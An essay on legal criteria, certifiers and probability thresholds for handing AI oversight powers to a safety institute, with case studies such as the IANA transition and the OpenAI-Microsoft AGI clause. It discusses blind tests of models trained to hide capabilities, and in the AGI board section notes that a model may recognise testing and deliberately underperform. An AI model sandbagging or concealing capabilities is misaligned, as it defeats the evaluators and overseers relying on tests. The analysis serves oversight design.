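The blind tests deserve the most weight because they show whether the institute can do its job, whereas many of the other criteria show only that it has something, such as a budget. The staffing criterion is still needed, because a small team might find every planted capability if it had three months, then fail when four companies release models in the same week.

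The institute's funding and legal powers depend on the legislature and the minister, so it cannot secure them itself. If a law can provide something directly, such as three years of funding, the law should do so instead of making it a condition that the minister could obstruct.

Independence is difficult to test in advance. Rules on dismissal and shareholdings remove some obvious means of pressure, but they don't show how the institute would respond to others. Better evidence would be a record of publishing findings that a minister or a large company disliked. A certifier can look for such a record, although the drafter can't require a conflict to occur.

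The criteria for AI systems address a problem that better staffing cannot solve. If two competent teams test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, testing methods are not yet good enough to justify a binding refusal. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Without one, the institute would have to work out for itself why a developer thinks its model is safe. If the receiving body is itself an AI system, it would also have to meet such criteria.

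The verification criterion is adapted from the geoengineering plan in which one participant deliberately breaks its limit to see whether the others notice. The invented institute may not need a separate criterion for public consent, since an elected legislature passed the law. Public consent matters more where a transfer would increase risk.

### How the US government gave up its role in internet naming

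The US government once used broad readiness criteria to decide whether to give up a power, and it published its reasoning in detail. The power concerned the domain name system, which converts names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. ICANN, a non-profit corporation, kept the system's central records, including the list of top-level domains such as .com, the allocation of numeric addresses and the codes that internet protocols rely on. It performed these tasks, known as the IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority) functions, under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

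NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) describes the agency's role as limited and clerical. When ICANN processed a change to the root zone, the master file of top-level domains, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the procedures and then authorised Verisign, which maintained the file, to make the change. NTIA had no part in managing addresses or protocol codes. But it chose the contractor, and in 2012 it awarded the contract through open competition, so ICANN could in principle have lost it. Ending the contract would remove that pressure on ICANN.

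The government intended from the start to leave. Its 1998 policy statement, the White Paper, called for private management of the system, and InternetNews' *U.S. to Hand Domain System Reins Over to Private Body* reported a plan to phase out government involvement by 30 September 2000. A slide in RIPE's *Remaining Transition Items* gives the same date as ICANN's target for settling its relationships with registries, registrars and root server operators. No authority transferred automatically when that date passed. NTIA gave ICANN a contract in 2000 and further contracts in 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012. In 2009 the two agreed on regular outside reviews of ICANN's accountability, security and other work.

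On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would complete the transfer and asked ICANN to convene the internet's users and operators to write a proposal. The proposal needed broad community support and had to meet four criteria:

- support and enhance the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make decisions together
- maintain the security, stability and resiliency of the domain name system
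- meet the needs and expectations of the customers of the IANA services
- maintain the openness of the internet.

NTIA also said it would reject any plan to replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental body. That exclusion was fairly easy to test, because anyone could read the proposal and see who would have votes. The four criteria were about as vague as "adequately prepared", but NTIA explained what it meant by each. Security, for example, included having no single point of failure, resisting attacks, recovering fully from any damage and operating in a stable legal environment.

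Three customer groups, for names, numbers and protocol codes, each wrote a plan for their own function. A fourth group worked on ICANN's accountability, and the names group made its plan conditional on the fourth group's reforms. The concern was that without the contract nobody could discipline ICANN's board. The reforms gave power over the board to five groups within ICANN, representing interests from domain registries to internet users and governments. Four of them could reject a budget or recall the whole board, and three could remove a single director or start a binding independent review. None of these actions could go ahead if more than one group objected.

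The process was deliberately slow. One group could petition to use a power, but it needed a second group's support before ICANN had to hold a forum on the dispute. If the forum didn't resolve it, the groups had 21 days to vote, and as a last resort they could enforce the result in a California court. Changing the most important bylaws now required approval from three-quarters of the board and the community's consent. A new subsidiary would run the naming function, and the names community could replace it if it failed, but only after trying every other remedy.

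ICANN submitted the full proposal on 10 March 2016. Its board had approved the bylaw changes by 27 May, so NTIA could assess adopted rules instead of a promise to adopt them.

To judge compliance, NTIA and other US agencies broke the criteria down into detailed questions. For each plan, NTIA filled in a chart with its answer to every question, a justification and citations to the proposal. *Internet Management* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, had recommended a structured evaluation. On GAO's recommendation, NTIA also used parts of a standard framework for internal controls, covering the organisation's environment, risk assessment and monitoring. NTIA marked some questions yellow, such as how the new subsidiary's board would demonstrate integrity, because the plan did not yet contain enough detail. It left these to be settled during implementation and did not count them as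 failures. Separately, a panel of outside experts in corporate governance judged a takeover of ICANN by governments or businesses extremely unlikely. On 9 June, NTIA (2016) announced that the proposal met its criteria.

Some members of Congress opposed the transfer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2015) describes a fear that hostile governments or the United Nations would gain undue influence over the internet. Congress barred NTIA from spending its 2015 funds on giving up its role (Congressional Research Service, *Internet Domain Names*). In June 2015 the House also passed a bill that would have required NTIA to certify to Congress that the proposal met certain criteria and then wait 30 legislative days, according to the Congressional Research Service. NTIA extended the contract by a year, to 30 September 2016, and could have extended it by three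 more years. It let the contract expire, and the transfer took effect on 1 October 2016, sixteen years after the original target.

The charts show how a drafter can make a broad criterion assessable by dividing it into questions and publishing a reason for each answer. But most of the evidence concerned the text of the plan. NTIA found that the proposal met customers' needs mainly because customers had written it, and that it preserved security largely because it left daily operations unchanged. An exception was a trial of changes to the root zone file. Domain Mondo (2016), citing Politico, reported that ICANN and Verisign had run the trial for 60 days without errors and that NTIA wanted a report by 12 August.

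This reliance on documents was reasonable for ICANN, which had performed the functions for about sixteen years. An AI oversight body about to receive a new power has no such record, so its criteria need to test performance more directly. NTIA could also wait, because the existing arrangement worked and extending the contract did little harm.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a statement with two conditions that are much harder to assess. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public support for the project, according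 to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, put the number of signatories at 32,214, including himself.

A survey could measure consensus, but someone would have to decide whom to ask. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best, but they have money at stake. Zeng Yi, a Chinese supporter of the statement, said at a US Senate discussion in 2026 that scientists had to stay independent and speak from science instead of interest, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He also said that AI with mathematically provable, 100 percent safety may be impossible. If so, "safely" would have to mean with an acceptable level of risk, and whoever wrote the survey would have to specify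 that level.

A readiness criterion could be based on a survey of experts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans on all tasks. A law could require two surveys about a particular project, a year apart, of a random panel of experts with no financial ties to developers. To meet the criterion, at least 90 percent of the panel would have to have read the project's safety case and put the chance of losing control below a stated figure in both surveys. This would be testable, but it would measure what experts believe, and they might all share the same mistake. Few people can also reliably tell a risk of one in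 a thousand from one in a hundred thousand.

Measured public support depends heavily on the question asked. Zvi reports that in the institute's own poll, 64 percent agreed with the statement's position and 5 percent supported the status quo, leaving 31 percent who chose neither. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, said in a debate that 95 percent of Americans in a new poll did not want to race to superintelligence (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). If he meant the same poll, he was counting the 31 percent on his side. An opponent could equally say that 36 percent had not backed the prohibition. A law would need to fix the question, the sample and the required majority beforehand, or use a referendum or a legislative vote. The question should also cover lifting the prohibition for a specific project, since people who support a ban today have not said what would change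 their minds.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the proposed ban and called it "nebulous". He argued that a statute would have to define superintelligence and would probably also cover useful, harmless systems, such as one that solved the outstanding problems of mathematics. He also argued that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban that covers this work would prevent anyone from producing the evidence needed to lift it, while an exemption for a licensed group would give that group a monopoly.

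The statement's defenders reply that it does not have to be a law. According to Zvi, the writer Scott Alexander defends vague statements of intent because they let people see how many others share their concern, and someone can then draw up specific plans. Tegmark compared the case to child labour, which he said people were right to want banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

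In the debate Tegmark added that a law would not need to define superintelligence. A company would have to convince independent experts, with numbers, that the risk of specified harms was low enough. He compared this to drug trials and to nuclear reactors, whose builders he said must calculate a risk of meltdown below one in 10,000 years. Ball doubted that this would work for AI. He said aviation regulators check many narrower claims about a plane's parts rather than ask for proof that it will never crash, and that such claims are hard to list for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected industries threatened by AI to use the regulator to block it.

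The child-labour reply is a good defence of a public statement, but it doesn't help anyone writing the clause. Tegmark's second reply is more useful to a drafter, although it replaces scientific consensus with expert approval of a safety case. Scher and colleagues wrote a draft agreement that defines what is forbidden much more precisely than when the ban would end. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (individual calculations) and requires approval for those above 10^22. The halt would last as long as it takes to solve "critical alignment challenges", meaning the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend.

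How much this vagueness matters depends on what happens when nobody can tell whether the conditions are met. Under the statement, the prohibition would continue. Supporters would regard that as the safe result, and critics would regard it as effectively a permanent ban. The same uncertainty would leave the invented institute without the power to block a dangerous release.

### How many blind tests are enough

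The invented institute needs a criterion that yields a clear result. Suppose an outside team trains some models in a set to have a dangerous capability, or a harmless stand-in for one, and to hide it in ordinary use. The institute tests the whole set without knowing which models have the hidden capability. The law requires good evidence that the institute's miss rate, the share of planted capabilities it fails to find, is below 5 percent.

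If the true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of finding every planted capability in n tests would be 0.95^n. For 95 percent confidence, the drafter chooses the smallest n that makes this chance 5 percent or less. Since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048, the institute must find the planted capability in all 59 of 59 tests. An institute with a higher miss rate would be less likely to pass.

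One permitted miss changes the sum. The chance of at most one miss is

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n − 1).

This is 0.052 for 92 tests and just under 0.05 for 93, so the institute would need at least 92 successes in 93 tests. The extra 34 planted models cost money, but they make the test fairer to a good institute. An institute with a true miss rate of 1 percent would pass the 59-test version 55 percent of the time and the 93-test version 76 percent of the time.

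The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real cases. If the outside team hides every capability in the same way, 59 successes may show only that the institute can detect that one method. The test set also has to include models with no hidden capabilities, with a limit on false alarms, because otherwise an institute could pass by declaring every model dangerous. The law should also limit retakes. An institute with a 5 percent miss rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 59-test version on a single attempt, but a 39 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

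This method is impractical for much stricter standards. Showing by trials alone that something fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A reactor's builder can instead calculate the risk from what engineers know about its parts. No one can yet do this for an advanced AI model, which is a serious difficulty for Tegmark's proposal.

### How many criteria to set

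Each extra criterion makes a premature transfer less likely, but also lowers the chance that authority is transferred at all. Suppose the invented institute has six criteria to meet by month 48 and has an 80 percent chance of meeting each one. If the criteria are independent, the chance of meeting all six is 0.8^6, or 26 percent. The institute would need about a 96 percent chance on each criterion to have an 80 percent chance of meeting them all.

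| Rule for the invented institute | Chance of passing by the date |
|---|---|
| All six criteria | 26% |
| Two essential criteria and any three of the other four | 52% |
| Any five of the six | 66% |

The last rule is risky because the criterion the institute misses might be the blind tests. The middle rule avoids this risk if the blind tests are one of the two essential criteria.

Criteria are rarely independent in practice. A generous budget helps with staff, expertise and verification, so the institute is more likely to meet every criterion. If all six always succeeded or failed together, the chance of meeting them all would be 80 percent. But a minister who cuts the budget can make the institute fail several criteria at once, so a drafter who expects obstruction should use a figure lower than 80 percent for each.

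### How sure to be before transferring

No set of criteria can prove that the institute is ready, so someone has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that it is ready. Let L_early be the loss from transferring the power to an unready institute and L_late the loss from withholding it from a ready one until the next decision. Transferring now has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_early, and waiting has an expected loss of p × L_late. Transferring is better when

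(1 − p) × L_early < p × L_late.

Adding p × L_early to both sides gives L_early < p × (L_early + L_late), and therefore

p > L_early / (L_early + L_late).

If a premature transfer would do four times as much harm as a late one, as might be the case at stage 3 of the invented institute, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the two would do equal harm, the threshold is 1/2, or 0.5. This might suit stage 2, where a premature transfer does less harm.

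The formula also explains the earlier example of a good and a poor signal, in which a premature transfer meant a loss of 30 and withholding the power meant a loss of 10. The threshold is therefore 30/40, or 0.75. The good signal raised the probability of readiness from 0.5 to 0.9, which is enough to justify a transfer. The poor signal raised it only to about 0.55, so a clause that transferred the power on that signal would usually be a mistake.

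The probability that the institute is ready depends on the test result, how likely it was to be ready before the test, and everything the test leaves out, so a pass at 95 percent confidence does not mean a 95 percent probability of readiness. The losses can also change while people wait. If more capable models double L_late and leave L_early the same, a threshold of 0.8 falls to 0.67. But an unready institute might also do more harm with more capable models, in which case the threshold could stay at 0.8. The argument about the ratio of these losses is partly political, and it is better for legislators to have it openly than to hide it in the number of evaluators the law requires.

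### Why criteria lose value when people are rewarded for meeting them

A measure usually works at first because good organisations tend to score well on it. For example, an institute with many evaluators is often capable. Once the law makes 40 evaluators a condition for gaining power, the institute has a reason to reach 40 by the easiest route, perhaps by giving junior analysts a new title. The number then rises without the institute becoming more capable. Economists call this Goodhart's law. It can happen without anyone lying, because staff who sincerely want the institute to succeed will also focus on what counts towards the transfer and neglect the rest.

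In the earlier example with the good signal, unready institutes passed 10 percent of the time and the expected loss was 2, compared with 5 if the power was never transferred. Suppose gaming lets unready institutes pass more often, while ready ones still pass 90 percent of the time. If unready institutes pass 30 percent of the time, the expected loss reaches 5, and above that rate using the criterion is worse than never transferring the power. Opponents can also make a ready institute fail, for instance by hiring away its best evaluators just before the test.

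Measures of activity are especially easy to inflate. NTIA cited more than 26,000 working hours and 33,000 emails as evidence of wide participation in the internet proposal, but people can raise an email count by sending more emails. The organisations behind the names plan also approved the final version without dissent, which was better evidence because each of them could have refused.

Criteria are harder to game when they test the task itself. To do well in blind tests, the institute has to find hidden capabilities, which is close to what it will have to do in stage 3. This holds only if it can't learn the answers in advance, so the law should make the standard and the method public but keep the test models secret, and the outside team should use new models each time. That team should not depend on the institute or the minister, since a certifier with a stake in the result can make the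 tests too easy or too hard. Political pressure for a particular result also affects ratings that rest on officials' judgement, such as those of readiness in Kosovo and Afghanistan.

Using several different measures also helps, because they are harder to fake all at once. But if every measure is required, the chance of meeting them all falls quickly as more are added. One compromise is to make only a few measures decisive and use the rest as warnings. For example, if the invented institute passed its blind tests while half its senior evaluators were leaving, the certifier would have to investigate before declaring it ready.

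An institute that knows its test will be in month 24 can borrow experts just for that month. The law could instead let the outside team choose random dates over a year and mix the planted models into the institute's ordinary work. It could also continue the tests after stage 3 begins, so that the institute gains little from preparing only for the transfer.

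## Choosing who declares the conditions met

The score from a blind test has no effect until the certifier, the person or body with the right to do so, declares that the institute has passed. A certifier with a stake in the result can misread a good test, delay the verdict or ask for another study.

The table compares the candidates for certifying stage 3 of the invented institute, when it would take over the minister's power over releases.

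| Possible certifier | What it gains from a yes | What it gains from a no | What it can see | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister (outgoing holder) | Freedom from blame for bad releases | Keeps the power | The institute's budget, staffing and reports | The head of government |
| The institute (receiving body) | The power to block | More time to prepare | Nearly everything about itself, including its weaknesses | The minister, who appoints its head |
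| The legislature | Credit for acting | Support from opponents of the transfer | What witnesses tell it | Voters |
| A court | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | The evidence that the parties submit | Almost nobody, if judges have tenure |
| An expert panel | Possibly influence or jobs at a stronger institute | Possibly goodwill from companies that fund its members | Technical evidence, if it has access | Whoever appoints its members |
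| An outside auditor | Repeat business, if the client wants a yes | Repeat business, if the client wants a no | Whatever its contract covers | The client, by hiring another auditor |
| Several who must agree | Depends on the member | Depends on the member | Their combined evidence, if they share it | Different people for each member |

The body giving up authority can judge fairly whether the conditions are met if it wants to leave. NTIA, which had little power to lose and had long meant to leave, approved the end of its own role in internet naming. A minister who values the power to suspend releases has a motive to withhold approval. The invented institute knows its own weaknesses best but also has the most to gain from hiding them, so its self-assessment is good evidence but should not decide whether the conditions are met.

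A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but few legislators could tell whether evaluators missed a capability through bad luck or poor methods. A court could easily check a score in the blind tests, but to assess the evaluators' judgement it would probably have to choose between opposing expert witnesses.

An expert panel can weigh technical evidence, but whoever picks its members can largely determine its verdict. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. An outside auditor who relies on the minister for a fee every year has a financial incentive to give the answer the minister prefers. The Californian panel's idea of letting state officials assign auditors to companies would weaken that incentive.

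Requiring several certifiers to agree protects against one who is biased towards approval, but gives each of them a veto. If three certifiers would each pass a ready institute 90 percent of the time and err independently, all three would pass it only 73 percent of the time. Requiring only two of the three to agree raises the chance of approval to 97 percent, although two careless certifiers could then outvote a careful one.

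### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how hard it can be to choose who certifies an AI capability. The contract covered commercial rights, not oversight, but some of those rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

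*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the condition to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. At first only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The company that stood to gain from declaring AGI therefore also decided whether it had been achieved. Industry observers warned that this left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's definitions and decisions, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*.

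In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed in 2023 on a narrower definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This gave the board less discretion than the charter's definition did. But profit is a weak signal of general intelligence, since a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product or lose money on a very general system. The test was also harder to verify than it looks, because a system's ability to generate profits can only be forecast until it has earned them.

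In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The panel could reject a declaration, but nothing in the announcement let it make one itself if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it. TechRepublic and Computing were therefore only partly right to report that the decision had moved from the board to the panel.

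Six months later the companies amended the agreement again. The table compares the terms that they published on each occasion.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Microsoft has exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud is the only one to offer OpenAI's programming interface, until AGI | Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |
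| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI, with safety guardrails | Through 2032 |
| Rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI | Apply until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

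The research methods in the third row are the confidential techniques for developing models, along with models meant only for research or internal use. They do not include model weights, architecture or the code that runs a model, so Microsoft would have lost less from a declaration of AGI under these terms than under the original clause. Microsoft's rights to the research methods would have ended at a declaration of AGI or at the 2030 date, whichever came first, so a dispute about AGI could not have extended them indefinitely.

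The October announcement did not specify who would choose the panel, how sure it had to be, how long it could take or whether either company could appeal. Computing reported that the two companies would establish the panel jointly, but their announcement does not mention this. It also did not define AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed an agreement worth billions that depended on the term. If the contract's definition was poor, an independent panel could have done little more than apply it impartially.

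On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published amended terms. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, also read the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" in the amended terms as removing the condition.

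The companies' own statements establish only that exclusivity and the revenue share no longer depend on AGI. The April statements neither keep nor cancel the expert panel, the condition on research methods or the limits on computing power, so these could still be in force. The note on the partnership in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, mentions the October 2025 agreement but not AGI or the panel.

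A fixed date suits a revenue share because two companies can divide income without knowing whether AGI exists. Uncertainty was also expensive because the sums were large. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue that year from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, part of which came from the revenue share.

### Outside checkers in law and in company promises

Several measures from 2026 rely on outside checkers, who could give a certifier evidence. California's governor approved one of these, SB 813, on 9 September, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. In a press release, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes a voluntary framework in which "independent verification organizations" will assess AI systems and models. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the framework, and the organisations will have to show appropriate expertise. The law takes effect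 on 1 January 2027.

An earlier, more ambitious version would have created a new state commission, according to an analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly. The commission would have written two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and a stricter one for systems that substantially exceed what the law requires. It would also have developed procedures to suspend auditors or end their registration. This version therefore settled who could remove an auditor, which a drafter should do before giving anyone's verdict legal force.

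Under SB 813, the organisations assess AI products, and developers can choose not to take part. A favourable assessment may reassure customers or regulators, but it does not give an oversight body a new power. The same is true of audits under California's AB 1405, also from September 2026, and of the annual audits in Illinois's SB 315, which start in 2028. Audit findings would start a new stage of oversight only if a law or contract made them a trigger.

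In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than auditors who visit once a year, and see it sooner. But access doesn't give them the right to decide whether the conditions have been met, and the company can ask them to leave unless a contract or law protects them.

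Such checkers could still help the invented institute's certifier. For example, embedded evaluators could tell the certifier whether the safeguards described in a developer's safety case are actually in place.

### A board to approve each step of an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a certifier with much more power, for a scenario in which the US government has centralised AGI development in one project under its control. Hastings-Woodhouse does not argue that this should or will happen. Congress would create a board with legal authority to permit or forbid the project's most important steps. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site.

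The project would need the board's approval at up to four kinds of checkpoint:

- before the main training run
- after that run, before further training refines the model
- before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research
- whenever the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint the technical teams would present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. If the teams could not make the case, the project would stop there, even if the science did not yet allow anyone to make one. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that watertight safety cases will be possible before the most advanced models can be built, and concludes that pauses are likely. Stopping would be much easier than continuing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, more senior people would have to approve a longer halt,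 and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. The President could also order a halt.

The model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to the same party, and the law requires members to have expertise in nuclear safety. That board can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the Energy Department does not have to follow the recommendations. The AGI board's decisions would be binding, which would make it more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

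One objection is that a handful of unelected experts would control an extremely powerful technology. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to questions of technical safety and leave strategy, such as whether to negotiate with a rival country after a pause, to other parts of government. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the boundary is unclear, because fear of falling behind a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts. A separate team would therefore estimate the risks at each checkpoint without deciding what to do about them. Outsiders with clearance could then at least see whether the board had accepted a 1 percent or a 10 percent risk.

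It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and those who knew the concepts saw more risk. The proposal is to choose members for their understanding of catastrophic risk, perhaps from CAISI or independent research groups such as METR. A critic could object that this favours people likely to vote no. Including specialists in testing defence technology, as the proposal also suggests, would only partly answer that objection.

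Political pressure could push the board the other way. A government that centralised AGI development to beat a rival might not tolerate a long pause, and the President would choose the board's members. The limit on party membership offers some protection. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, every approval would need at least one member from outside the largest party. But Congress could change the law, and no voting rule helps if all five members rely on the same misleading evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model may recognise when it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

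It is reasonable for the board to refuse by default, because each approval increases risk. But that default, like the geoengineering rule, would not suit the transfer of power to an oversight body.

### Burden of proof, silence and appeal

Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear. In the AGI project, the technical teams bear it. The invented institute should probably bear it for stage 3, where a premature transfer does more harm. For stage 2, the law could put the burden on objectors, so the certifier would have to open that stage unless someone showed, for example, that the institute could not keep companies' secrets.

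A law also has to say what happens if the certifier gives no answer. Silence can count as a yes, as it would for developers under the American framework for CAISI's evaluations. In the invented law, a silent certifier could hold up stage 3 for two years, from month 24 until the legislature votes at month 48. The law could prevent this with a shorter time limit:

> The certifier shall answer an application within 60 days, with published reasons. It may extend this period once, by 30 days. If it does not answer in time, a reserve panel shall decide within a further 60 days.

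A reserve panel is better here than an automatic approval or refusal, which would reward one side for obstructing the certifier. Published reasons matter for refusals as well as approvals. A certifier that worries about its reputation will tend to refuse, because a mistaken approval may cause a scandal and few people will ever notice a mistaken refusal.

Companies may want to appeal if the certifier declares the conditions met, as may the institute if it declares them unmet. A court could check whether the certifier followed the law, considered the required evidence and was free of conflicts of interest. It should not repeat the technical assessment, because the court would then be deciding whether the conditions were met. If it found a serious error, it could send the decision back to the certifier.

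The law should also specify whether stage 3 begins while an appeal is pending. If every appeal suspends the transfer, a company can delay it by filing one. But if the stage begins despite an appeal, the institute might block a release using a power it turns out not to have. A compromise is to let the stage begin unless the court orders a suspension, and to give the court 60 days to rule. To limit repeat applications, the law could require the institute to wait six months after a refusal before applying again.

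### How much a yes is worth

Even an honest certifier makes mistakes, and how often it makes them determines how much confidence its approval justifies. Suppose that before the verdict the invented institute is as likely to be ready as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The certifier passes 90 percent of ready institutes and wrongly passes 20 percent of unready ones. A ready institute is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unready one. A pass therefore raises the odds of readiness to 4.5 to 1. The probability of readiness is then 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, just above the 0.8 threshold for stage 3.

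If the certifier instead passes 60 percent of unready institutes, the odds of readiness after a pass rise only to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 to 1. That is a probability of 60 percent, far too low for the transfer. A probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so a certifier that passes 90 percent of ready institutes can pass at most 0.9/4, or 22.5 percent, of unready ones.

The table adds a certifier who dislikes saying yes, as a minister about to lose power might.

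| Invented certifier | Passes ready institutes | Passes unready institutes | Probability of readiness after a yes | Probability of readiness after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Reluctant | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The reluctant minister's approval is the most convincing of the three, because it goes against the minister's interests. But the minister would also refuse 60 percent of ready institutes. The law could therefore open stage 3 if the minister approves and refer the case to an expert panel if the minister refuses. The panel would need to be stricter than the careful certifier in the table, since the minister's refusal is still some evidence against the institute. If the panel's mistakes were independent of the minister's and it also passed 90 percent of ready institutes, it could pass no more than about 14 percent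 of unready ones.

How much a yes can be trusted also depends on how likely the institute was to be ready in the first place. If that chance was only 25 percent, a yes from the careful certifier would raise it to 60 percent. So a certifier who is good enough for a well-funded institute may not be for one that has lost half its staff.

Adding more lenient certifiers is an inefficient remedy. If two certifiers make independent mistakes and both say yes, the probability that the institute is ready rises from 50 to 69 percent. With three it rises to 77 percent, and with four to 84 percent, but all four would pass a ready institute only 66 percent of the time. If they all relied on the same report, the extra signatures might add almost no evidence of readiness.

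A legislature will rarely know a certifier's error rates in advance, but it could estimate them. Before the certifier saw the real application, an outside team could give it files on fictional institutes, some with serious hidden flaws. If the certifier passed 90 percent of the sound institutes and a third of the flawed ones, its approval would raise the probability that the real applicant was ready from 50 percent to only 73 percent. The legislature would then need more evidence or a different certifier.

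## Carrying out the changeover and keeping a way back

After the certifier approves the changeover, the institute in the example still needs legal authority, staff who can use it, and the files and accounts they work with. Stage 3 is the hardest changeover because the minister loses the right to suspend releases as the institute gains the right to block them. Nobody will suspend a dangerous model if each thinks the other is dealing with it, and the company may receive contradictory orders if both think the case is theirs.

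### Legal basis and appointments

The law has to end the minister's power and start the institute's at the same moment. If the old power ends on 1 March but the new one needs a further order to take effect, nobody can suspend a release in the meantime. A single provision that makes both changes removes this risk, as long as no one can bring only part of it into force.

Ireland's law on enforcing the EU AI Act arranged for one role to pass to a new body without a gap but left another unsettled. In 2025 the government gave enforcement to existing regulators, such as the Central Bank, and designated an interim single point of contact to deal with the European Commission. In February 2026 it planned to make a new AI Office both the point of contact and a market surveillance authority, the EU's term for a body that enforces the Act. The bill of 17 June dropped the office's enforcement role, Mondaq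 (2026) reported. Section 42 revoked the interim designation and confirmed the office as the point of contact. But the EU AI Act requires the point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. According to another Mondaq article (2026), the minister said secondary legislation would give the office this status before 2 August.

The bill passed without amendment, and the President signed it on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026). When the minister announced the office's establishment on 30 July, its enforcement status was still only planned. The Act came into force on 31 July, two days before most of the EU AI Act began to apply, and Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes the office as already coordinating the other regulators.

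The practical loss was probably small, since even the February plan gave the office no sector of its own to supervise. The Irish Times (2026) lists 15 national authorities in the Irish system. The greater risk is that an AI system fits none of their sectors. The office can receive a complaint about such a system and pass it on, but without enforcement powers it can't inspect the company.

Appointments can also lag behind the law. On 30 September 2026 the UK's Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office as the data protection regulator. The regulator's powers stayed the same, but they passed from one person, the Commissioner, to a group of members who decide collectively. Parliament had passed the law 15 months earlier, yet the Commission started with an interim chief executive, seven non-executive members and no permanent chair, according to the Department for Digital,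 Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In Ireland, The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported the appointments on 5 August, five days after the Act came into force.

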